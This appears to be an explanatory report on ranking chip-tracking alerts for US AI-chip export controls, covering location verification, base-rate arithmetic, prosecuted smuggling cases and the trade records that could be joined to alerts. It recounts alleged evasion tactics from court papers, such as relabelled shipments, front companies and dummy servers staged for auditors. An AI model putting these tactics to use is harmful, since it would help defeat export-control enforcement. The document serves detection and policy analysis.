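# Ranking Chip-Tracking Alerts by Risk: Combining Location Data with Trade and Customer Records

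## What is a chip-tracking alert, and why would alerts need ranking?

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. The restrictions began in 2022 and mainly target China. Smugglers get around them by diversion, which means sending a controlled chip to a place or user, or putting it to a use, that its export authorization does not allow. Location verification is any method of checking that an exported chip is where it is supposed to be. A failed check produces a chip-tracking alert, a notice that the evidence of the chip's location is missing, is inconsistent or puts the chip outside its approved location.

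Most of these alerts don't necessarily mean smuggling, so someone has to triage them, deciding which to review first, which to review later and which to close. One way to do this would be to give each alert a risk score, an estimate of how likely it is to be a real diversion. The score would draw on the location evidence, shipment records, the number of chips involved, the risk of the end user (the organization that finally operates the chips) and the history of the reseller (a company that buys chips or servers and sells them on). This is still a proposal for chips, although customs services and banks have long ranked their own alerts.

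### Controlled chips and the route they take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces export controls. It sorts goods by classification number, and the relevant ones here are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers both. Whether a chip is controlled depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers in each operation. Exporting a controlled chip requires permission, which BIS may grant. For instance, the US still allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell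 Chip Sales to China* (2026).

The route from factory to data center makes the permission hard to enforce. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, who had just co-written a study of chip tracking. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so American officers have few chances to stop a shipment. The designer often does not sell to the end user either. A chip may go to a server manufacturer, then a distributor, then a reseller, and finally the organization that uses it. Each sale is an opportunity for diversion and adds another company between the designer and whoever could say where the chip went.

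BIS already looks for smuggled chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures, and end-use checks, which are visits by or for a government to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and is being used as declared. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. Feldgoise expects some smuggling to continue despite enforcement and describes the aim as finding and breaking up the large rings. In this account, location checks would help by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs.

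### How a location check produces an alert

The CSET team compared five ways of locating a chip: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and the timing of network signals. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four of the team's criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inventory software is cheap and already common, but it relies on the data center operator, who has a motive to falsify the list.

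In an inspection, a visitor compares the serial numbers on the racks with those in the paperwork, and any mismatch is an alert. In signal timing, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometers away.

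Suppose a license allows a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from a test server in Singapore. A reply in 5 milliseconds places the chip within 500 kilometers of the server, which rules out China. A reply in 30 milliseconds places it within 3,000 kilometers, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. The slow reply is therefore weak evidence, since it neither confirms that the chip is at the approved site nor shows that it is elsewhere. To prove that the chip is in the wrong place, the verifier needs a quick reply to a server in the wrong region. A chip that answers a Hong Kong server in 2 milliseconds, for example, is within 200 kilometers of Hong Kong and cannot be in Malaysia.

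An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. For that reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that set out the idea, judged the method much harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell one country from another in most places, but not to tell neighboring warehouses apart.

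Real networks are slower than bare fiber, which causes false alarms. The post *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location* describes a repeatable test from September 2024 that timed replies from the nearest Amazon and Microsoft cloud sites to a computer in British Columbia. Amazon's replies were several times faster. Microsoft's were so slow that the server could have been across the Pacific, although the nearest sites were in the western United States. A verifier can reduce false alarms by sending many messages and keeping the fastest reply, because one fast reply is enough to show that a chip is nearby. But a chip whose connection always takes a roundabout route will still fail.

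The timing measurement must also come from the right chip. Modern AI chips carry a secret cryptographic key that they can use to prove their identity, a process called attestation. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), engineers have used attestation to build a rough version of the timing check for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own.

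Three different alerts can come out of all this, and they carry different weight.

- **Wrong place.** An inspector finds the chip at another site, or a reply time puts it near a server where it has no business being. This is the strongest location evidence, and a competent smuggler will take care not to produce it.
- **No answer.** The chip does not reply, or replies too slowly to confirm the approved site. A chip that has gone to China and sits behind a closed network looks like this. So does a chip in a box. Avellar (2026), summarizing the same IAPS study, points out that timing checks offer little visibility during shipping and warehousing, before anyone has installed the chip.
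- **Inconsistent identity.** The records contradict each other: one key replies from two places, or a serial number on the rack does not match the chip's own credentials. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract a chip's key and so let another device impersonate it. They propose recognizing each chip by quirks of its hardware instead, and reached up to 100% re-identification, though only in small tests.

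Innocent causes of an alert include a congested network, a rack without power, a warehouse delay, a board swapped during a repair, and an unrecorded move between buildings.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Three developments in the last weeks of 2026 make a large flow of alerts likely. One is the Chip Security Act, a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that month, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could do such tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,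 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview with Foster in MIT Technology Review.

By July the Act was in the manager's amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill, a package of changes that the bill's leaders put forward together, according to a news item from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed its inclusion. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the measure needed from the negotiators, who expected to release the final defense text within days. As of 5 December the Act is not law.

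The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits or inventories, formal declarations by companies, and location signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise ones, which would give an operator time to move the evidence. The choice of method also affects how much triage is needed, because a yearly audit yields a handful of findings per site, while automatic signals can yield alerts every day.

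The reporting duty matters most for this subject. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to issue a rule requiring that BIS be notified of every case where a mechanism "fail[s] to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. That wording would cover far more than chips in the wrong place, including any chip that still isn't responding when the time for repairs runs out. The tracking requirement also has a one-year deadline, so a law signed this month would require tracking by December 2027 at the latest.

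On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies whose business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It gave no start date. The tool relies on signal delay and on data that servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also keep visiting customer sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips, while one estimate puts the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone at over 450,000. It also probably covers the wrong chips for catching smugglers in the act, since a company that agrees to install monitoring software is less likely than most to be running a smuggling ring. Diversion from such a fleet would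 show up mainly as chips dropping out of it.

BIS has widened what counts as a violation. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a license for chips bound for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from this second requirement. The rule also formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

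No location check can detect diversion by use, such as unlicensed remote access. A data center in Johor can keep each chip on the approved rack, answer every signal in 5 milliseconds, and still rent the machines to a Chinese company without the required license. This sets off no alert, and only customer records would reveal it.

The five-country requirement creates more work for honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, said that customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Alerts that BIS could not sort would add to that work.

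### Why most alerts are false when diversion is rare

A check's recall is the share of real diversions that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real diversions. A check can have high recall but very low precision, usually because the base rate, the share of all chips that have been diverted, is low.

Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent chips that the check flags by mistake. Then

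precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The figures below are invented for illustration. They are based on 100,000 tracked chips and a hypothetical, very good check with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Base rate (illustration) | Diverted chips | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
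| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

When one chip in a thousand is diverted and the check wrongly flags one innocent chip in a hundred, eleven out of twelve alerts are false, because innocent chips so greatly outnumber diverted ones. An office with time to open only 100 of the 1,089 files, chosen at random, would find about eight of the 90 diverted chips the check had flagged.

The count of alerts also overstates the number of separate problems. If a cable break cuts off a site with 5,000 chips, that one event produces 5,000 no-answer alerts. It makes more sense to review cases, which are groups of alerts that share an owner, site, shipment or seller. Grouping leaves fewer items to review, but an investigator still needs other evidence to confirm that the cable broke.

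The check is identical in all three rows of the table, and only the population changes. Nobody knows the true base rate for exported chips, but it is surely far higher among servers that went through a reseller with a record of missing shipments than among those in a large, audited cloud company's own halls. As another illustration, suppose two no-answer alerts come from Malaysia, each for 64 chips. A university that has run a computing center for twenty years bought the first batch. A company formed four months ago bought the second, through a reseller whose previous customer has vanished. The location evidence is the same for both, and no improvement in signal timing will separate them. An analyst can separate them by using licenses, invoices, shipping documents and company registers to work out which row of the table each alert belongs in.

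## What warning signs did prosecuted smuggling cases leave behind?

Since August 2025, US prosecutors have brought at least six cases against people they accuse of smuggling AI chips to China. The court papers are the best public evidence of how diversion looks in company registers, invoices and shipping documents. Analysts need that evidence to tell apart two alerts with identical location data. Most of the cases are still at the stage of unproven allegations. At least two of the 16 people charged have pleaded guilty, as has one company.

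### The guilty pleas

Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025. The Justice Department announced the pleas that December in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, as part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The shipping papers misstated the goods and the recipients, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

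In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers." The US attorney in Houston called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources." The Justice Department's release does not give the number of chips or explain how investigators first noticed Hsu.

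The other plea comes from the largest case, in New York. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Prosecutors had charged him in March alongside Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office.

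The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes an indictment centered on an unnamed company in Southeast Asia. At the defendants' direction, this company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many were assembled in the United States and shipped through Taiwan to the buyer in Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. False records named the buyer as the end user. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of those servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

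Sun must testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. The account is therefore still an allegation against Liaw and Chang. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

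### The unproven charges

Operation Gatekeeper also led to charges against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT firm. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates obtained Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who claimed the goods were for American customers or for countries where exports needed no license. Workers at US warehouses allegedly swapped the Nvidia labels for those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN," and the export papers described the contents as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly directed discussions about a story to persuade the authorities to release detained goods.

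ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, left the clearest paper trail. In August 2025, the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* announced charges against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang for exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips without licenses. The shipments included H100s, according to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. ALX opened shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for such chips in October 2022. It sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but none of the supposed recipients paid for the goods. The money came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators learned this from export records, business records and company websites. They then searched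 the office and found phone messages about shipping chips through Malaysia to evade the law. Geng and Yang had not entered pleas when the charges were announced.

The newest American case also comes from the Los Angeles area. Agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Lui allegedly sent servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false documents naming permitted end users. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Kuala Lumpur. A co-conspirator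 later told a Malaysian official that they had gone to a buyer based in China.

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen over exports of Nvidia chips to China. The buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Raymond's electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied the chips. About 400 A100s reached China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, which involved ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s.

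On 13 November 2026, Singapore's police charged a company officer, Shi Bingzhe, and two firms, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, over an alleged server fraud, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies. The two firms allegedly obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). That is about 22 servers per transaction, so an analyst who ranked each purchase by size would see only modest orders and miss the combined total. In Taiwan, Keelung prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip entered China.

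### Seven signs and who could see them

Nearly all of these schemes used a false end user, but that is the offense itself rather than a warning sign. An analyst needs signs that are visible in documents or buildings before anyone knows the end user is false. The six American cases contain these possible signs.

| Sign | Where it appears | Who could see it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Newly formed buyer | ALX | Anyone who checked a company register, before shipment |
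| Business unrelated to computing | Florida (Janford Realtor) | The seller, before shipment |
| Payment from a third party | ALX, EarthMade, Florida, Hao Global | The receiving company and its bank, often before shipment |
| Freight forwarder as consignee (the named recipient) | ALX; at EarthMade, shipping companies were the payers | Anyone who read the export filing, at shipment |
| Relabelled or misdescribed goods | ALX, Gong, Hao Global, New York | An officer who opened the box |
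| Order beyond the buyer's power or space | None directly; New York comes closest, with servers supposedly in a rented warehouse | A seller who asked where the servers would run, before shipment |
| Stock staged for auditors | New York | Investigators, months after shipment |

Unexplained money appears in four of the six cases, more than any other sign. Misdescribed goods appear in three, counting Gong and Hao Global as one case because both belong to Operation Gatekeeper. But the companies that sold the chips could not easily notice the odd payments, because a supplier selling to a front company sees an American company paying its own bill. Only the front and its bank see the wire transfer from China.

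Nobody reports that an order exceeded a buyer's electricity supply, although a shell company would struggle to show that it could power the chips it ordered. Hao Global had almost no assets but handled at least $160 million worth of chips. A supplier would have learned a good deal by asking for the data center's address and power contract.

### What sellers caught before shipment

Prosecutors filed the sixth American case in Georgia in March 2026. No chips left the country, because the companies on the other side of the deal asked questions. The Justice Department alleges in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* that Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, in a Thai company's name. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed an export license for China. English signed a certificate that the servers weren't going to China, and in January 2024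 he paid more than $20 million toward the order.

The seller, an unnamed California hardware company, was preparing a compliance review when English asked it to add two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to the emails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. The chip's designer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

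The certificate was in order, so the deal would have passed a check of the paperwork alone. The warning sign was that the supposed buyer never took part in buying $170 million worth of servers. The table omits this sign because it exists only in correspondence, but it may be one of the more useful ones.

English allegedly went back to the same seller in April 2024 with an order for 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, and that deal failed too. A risk score that followed the intermediary would have taken into account the order that failed six months earlier, which a score attached only to the buyer would have missed because the company name was different. But a sale that never happens produces no export record, so other sellers wouldn't know about the failed order unless the first seller reported it.

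Until recently, a diversion through Southeast Asia could also look lawful at the port. In one Los Angeles case, EconoTimes reports, the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore appeared valid because those destinations did not require licenses at the time. Under a rule that took effect in November 2026, such shipments require a license if the buyer is headquartered outside the United States, so BIS will have an application to examine before the chips move.

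### What came out only afterwards

In the New York case, prosecutors allege that the defendants tried to pass inspections by setting up thousands of dummy servers, nonworking physical replicas, where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, although the real machines had already gone to China. On 18 December, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

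In September 2025, the buyer's file included a recent audit that had found all the expected stock, but the auditors had only counted labels and boxes. A simple scoring system would have wrongly lowered the buyer's risk score because of this audit. A passed check should reduce suspicion only to the extent that it is hard to fake.

Prosecutors also rely heavily on private messages, which no triage system would have. In the Georgia case, Zheng allegedly told Kelly not to mention China in a message recruiting partners, to avoid attracting the US government's attention.

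### What a location alert would have added

A location check would have been most useful against the dummy servers. A replica without a working chip cannot sign a reply, so a check on the day of the August audit would have gotten no reply from the machines the auditors were counting.

However, the servers were supposedly in storage, and a genuine server in a box sends no signal either. The alert would have been persuasive only alongside the purchase records, because few companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers, which lose value quickly, and then leave them in boxes for three months. An inspector who saw both facts could have picked a few machines and asked the buyer to plug them in.

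The $510 million worth of servers left by mid-May 2025, the Commerce inspection came in December, and the charges followed in March 2026. Alerts could have started in summer 2025 if the buyer had been required to turn the servers on by a fixed date.

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, cited the Florida case as a reason to require location verification, according to The Edge Singapore. The case offers some support for this, because a lack of response to location checks from the first batch of A100s might have prompted someone to question the second. But the working prototype of the timing check is for the H100, a newer chip.

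In other cases a location check would have added little. No chips left the country in the Georgia case. Gong's associates allegedly told sellers that some chips were staying in the United States, and Hao Global's paperwork listed its chips as adapter modules. A scheme that starts tracking a chip when an exporter declares it would have missed these chips. To include them, it would have to track every chip from the factory onward, including those sold in the United States.

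### BIS's own red flags

BIS has long published "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to its export regulations that lists red flags for exporters. The red flags include a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, a customer with little or no business background, a freight forwarder listed as the final destination, an abnormal shipping route, and a buyer who declines routine installation, training or maintenance. An exporter who notices a red flag is supposed to resolve it before shipping. In May 2025 BIS added guidance on advanced chips, in which it advises sellers to watch for a data center that cannot show it has the power, cooling and space to run what it has ordered.

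The list fits the prosecuted cases well. Janford Realtor matches the first flag, Hao Global the second and ALX the third. The flag about declined installation deserves more attention than it gets in the court papers, because a buyer who plans to send the servers on to China doesn't need an engineer to install them in Kuala Lumpur.

These cases expose a weakness in the guidance, which depends on the exporter being honest. ALX and EarthMade were themselves the exporters. In the New York case, the manufacturer had a compliance team, but prosecutors allege that its co-founder and the head of its Taiwan office helped prepare false records that deceived the team. An outside reviewer of the same order would have had no colleague vouching for the buyer.

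BIS's list also gives no weights. It matters a great deal for ranking alerts whether one honest buyer in ten shows a given flag or one in two, but it doesn't matter much for the list's purpose, which is to help sellers decide when to ask questions.

### Why the caught cases may mislead

Prosecuted cases are a small and skewed sample of smuggling. Dennis counts about $974 million in diverted chips and servers across four of the cases. EarthMade ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each, which is $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that illustrative price, $974 million would buy about 28,000 chips, or about 6% of the 450,000 smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, by one estimate. The other 94% may have left quite different records.

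These six cases may not represent chip smuggling as a whole. US prosecutors can most easily reach people in the United States, and each case involves an American company or someone living there. A scheme in which a foreign distributor sells to a foreign buyer is less likely to end in a US courtroom. The press releases also present the evidence that best proves guilt, which may not be what first raised suspicion. A risk score built to recognize these cases would therefore partly reflect what US prosecutors can reach and prove.

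Lawful buyers show many of the same signs. ALX was founded around the time of the October 2022 licensing rules, but so were many honest AI companies, as ChatGPT appeared the following month. Small importers use freight forwarders because they have no customs staff. A parent company or an investor may pay a startup's bills. The prosecuted cases can show roughly how often smugglers display a sign, but not how often honest buyers do. An analyst needs both figures to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears in real diversions than in innocent alerts.

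Smugglers also read the guidance. According to the Georgia complaint, Kelly told English in June 2023 that a seller wanted more details about his company, its customers and its revenue. English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." A website, a company profile and a signed certificate are easy to fake, so they are weak evidence that a buyer is legitimate. A data center with a power connection and running machines is much harder to fake. Even the New York defendants, who allegedly staged thousands of replicas, did so in a warehouse, not a working data center.

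Some transfers might show none of the seven signs. Some US-based companies with Chinese owners have leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), citing a CBS News investigation. Such a buyer could be an established computing business that pays its own invoices, so an analyst would have to check who owns it and who its customers are. An American address isn't reassuring either, because ALX, EarthMade, Hao Global and Janford Realtor all had one.

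## Which trade and customer records could be joined to an alert?

A chip-tracking alert might contain only a serial number, a date and a record that the chip took too long to reply. It does not name the buyer, the reseller or the person who signed for the delivery. Chip designers, server makers, freight companies, customs services and company registries hold those details in records kept for other purposes, and an analyst would have to link these records one at a time.

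### From a serial number to an owner

An alert can be joined to other records through the chip's cryptographic key, which the designer can match to a serial number. Data center chips often leave the factory on baseboards, circuit boards that connect up to eight chips. A server maker builds each baseboard into a machine with its own serial number, and the maker's build records show which chips each machine contains. A packing list or invoice then links the machine to an order, a date and a delivery address. The name on the order can be looked up in a company register to find the company's directors and shareholders. Each later resale creates another invoice, held by a different company.

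Server makers can already trace part of this chain. At a press conference on 30 November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). But a maker's records normally end at its own delivery, so tracing the rest of the journey requires the Malaysian buyer's records.

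The chain has four links: key to serial number, serial number to server, server to shipment, and shipment to owner. For example, if an analyst could complete each link 90% of the time, the whole chain would hold about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Links would also fail more often in smuggling cases, where failures do the most harm, because smugglers have a reason to break the chain, though many honest companies keep bad records too.

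These records could supply the links or help an analyst judge the companies at the end of them:

| Record | What it shows | Who holds it | When it arrives | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export filing | Exporter, recipient, goods, value, destination | Census Bureau and US customs; BIS has access | Usually before departure | Goods that never touch the US; false declarations |
| Bill of lading or air waybill | Shipper, recipient, route, weight | Carriers and freight forwarders; data brokers hold some | At shipment; weeks later from brokers | A forwarder's name may hide the buyer's |
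| Foreign customs data | Trade by product code, sometimes by shipment | Foreign customs services and data brokers | Weeks to months later | Broad codes; governments may not share |
| License file | Approved buyer, end user and quantity | BIS | Before export | Permission is not proof of delivery |
| Reports that rules require | Exempt sales, failed location checks | Exporters and BIS | On the rule's schedule | The reporting company may be the smuggler |
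| Serial-number and warranty records | Chips in each server, first delivery, repairs | Chip designers and server makers | At sale; at repair | Later resales |
| Reseller sales report | Next buyer and quantity | Reseller and manufacturer | Often monthly or quarterly | False names; further resales |
| Company register | Founding date, directors, former names, some owners | National registries | Days to a year after a change | Stand-in owners; closed registers |
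| Sanctions lists and Entity List | Restricted organizations and their known aliases | US Treasury and BIS, in public | Often years after the conduct | New front companies |
| Power and building evidence | Whether a site could run the chips | Utilities, landlords, planning offices, satellite firms | Sometimes before the chips | Capacity does not show whose chips are inside |
| Covert tracker | Where one package went | Investigators | Nearly live | Very few shipments; repacking |

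### Records of movement

Exporters must file electronically for most goods worth more than $2,500 that leave the United States, and for any shipment that needs a license. Officers can therefore check the named recipient against a watch list before the shipment leaves. But a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia produces no US filing. Exporters also don't have to list chip serial numbers, so even an accurate filing is hard to match to a particular alert.

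Hao Global's first purchase shows how sales and shipping records can be hard to match. The Wire China reports that in October 2024 the company bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, and that its owner told Lenovo's compliance team they were for an end user in the United States. The real buyer was in Shenzhen. The next month, a courier collected the goods in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Lenovo's records would have put up to 480 chips in the United States, while the shipping papers misdescribed the goods. Without serial numbers in both sets of records, an analyst can't be sure that they cover the same chips. Even the quantities may differ, because the same shipment can be correctly recorded as 60 baseboards or 480 chips.

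A bill of lading is a sea carrier's receipt for cargo, and an air waybill is the equivalent for air cargo. When a forwarder combines several customers' goods, the carrier's main document may name only the forwarder, while a separate document between the forwarder and its customer names the buyer. Data brokers sell many sea cargo records, but AI servers are valuable enough to ship by air, and air cargo records are much harder to buy.

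The goods description may also be false. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, declared as "computer components." The papers listed Malaysia as a transit point, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October Malaysia reported intercepting another $12.2 million worth of servers, labeled as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Searching the declarations for "GPU" or "server" would have missed both shipments.

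Yet some sellers declare the chip model openly. In *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner reports finding export data on six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. According to the report, the Vietnamese company Etron sent 8 A100s to a firm in Hong Kong in July 2024 and 16 more in October. This is good evidence about those shipments, but searching for declared chip models finds only exporters who are careless or see no risk.

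Analysts can use advertisements to identify exporters to search for in trade records. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, by the corporate data seller WireScreen, describes a Chinese reseller, Foshan Runli Technology, that used Telegram to offer Russian buyers 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. According to the post, the servers were in Malaysia and would travel through Hong Kong. A commercial trade database showed that Runli had sent semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years. An advertisement alone is weak evidence because a reseller can advertise stock it doesn't have.

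Malaysia's export notices could also show whether a chip left the country without permission. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for exports of high-performance US AI chips, and companies must notify the government at least 30 days before shipping them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). If a chip imported into Malaysia responds to a server in Hong Kong and no notice exists, the exporter has probably broken Malaysian law as well. BIS would need Malaysia's help to check. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that Malaysia's customs and enforcement agencies are assisting a government review of such shipments.

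### Permissions, repairs and resales

The license file is the natural first record to join to a location alert because it shows where the chip is allowed to be. Many chips that reached Malaysia and Singapore before the November 2026 rule have no license file, and sales to buyers exempt from the rule will produce only an exporter's report.

The rule will also produce records about customers. According to Morrison Foerster, its remote-access requirement applies once a data center supplies the restricted customers with a combined total of more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centers already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. License applications could give BIS a first look at who rents chips that stay in the data center, at least at the companies that apply.

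Warranty records are most useful for clearing false alarms. If a technician replaces a faulty board, the serial number in the rack will no longer match the original invoice, but the repair record will show the replacement. A warranty claim from the wrong country would suggest smuggling, but a buyer of smuggled chips has good reason to use an independent repair shop.

Manufacturers depend on resellers to learn where their chips go after the first sale. Many distributors report their sales to manufacturers, but a report typically covers only one resale, and a dishonest distributor can invent the customer. Nvidia's published accounts can't replace these reports because they group revenue by where customers are billed, not by where the chips go (TrendForce, 2025).

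A very large order can create better evidence because it may trigger an inspection. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, quotes a press account of a broker calling himself William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to require an Nvidia inspection to confirm proper installation. The study still includes 2,400 chips from William in its table of alleged smuggling, so an analyst would need to know what the inspectors checked and whether anyone went back.

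### Who stands behind the buyer

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia while changing hands more than once. Thairath, a Thai news outlet, reports that a Chinese gaming company, 7Road, sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands firm controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. That firm sold Megaspeed in November 2023 to a Singapore shell company, whose owner is now Megaspeed's chief executive. A search of current shareholders would miss the connection to China, so the analyst needs dated records of past owners and names.

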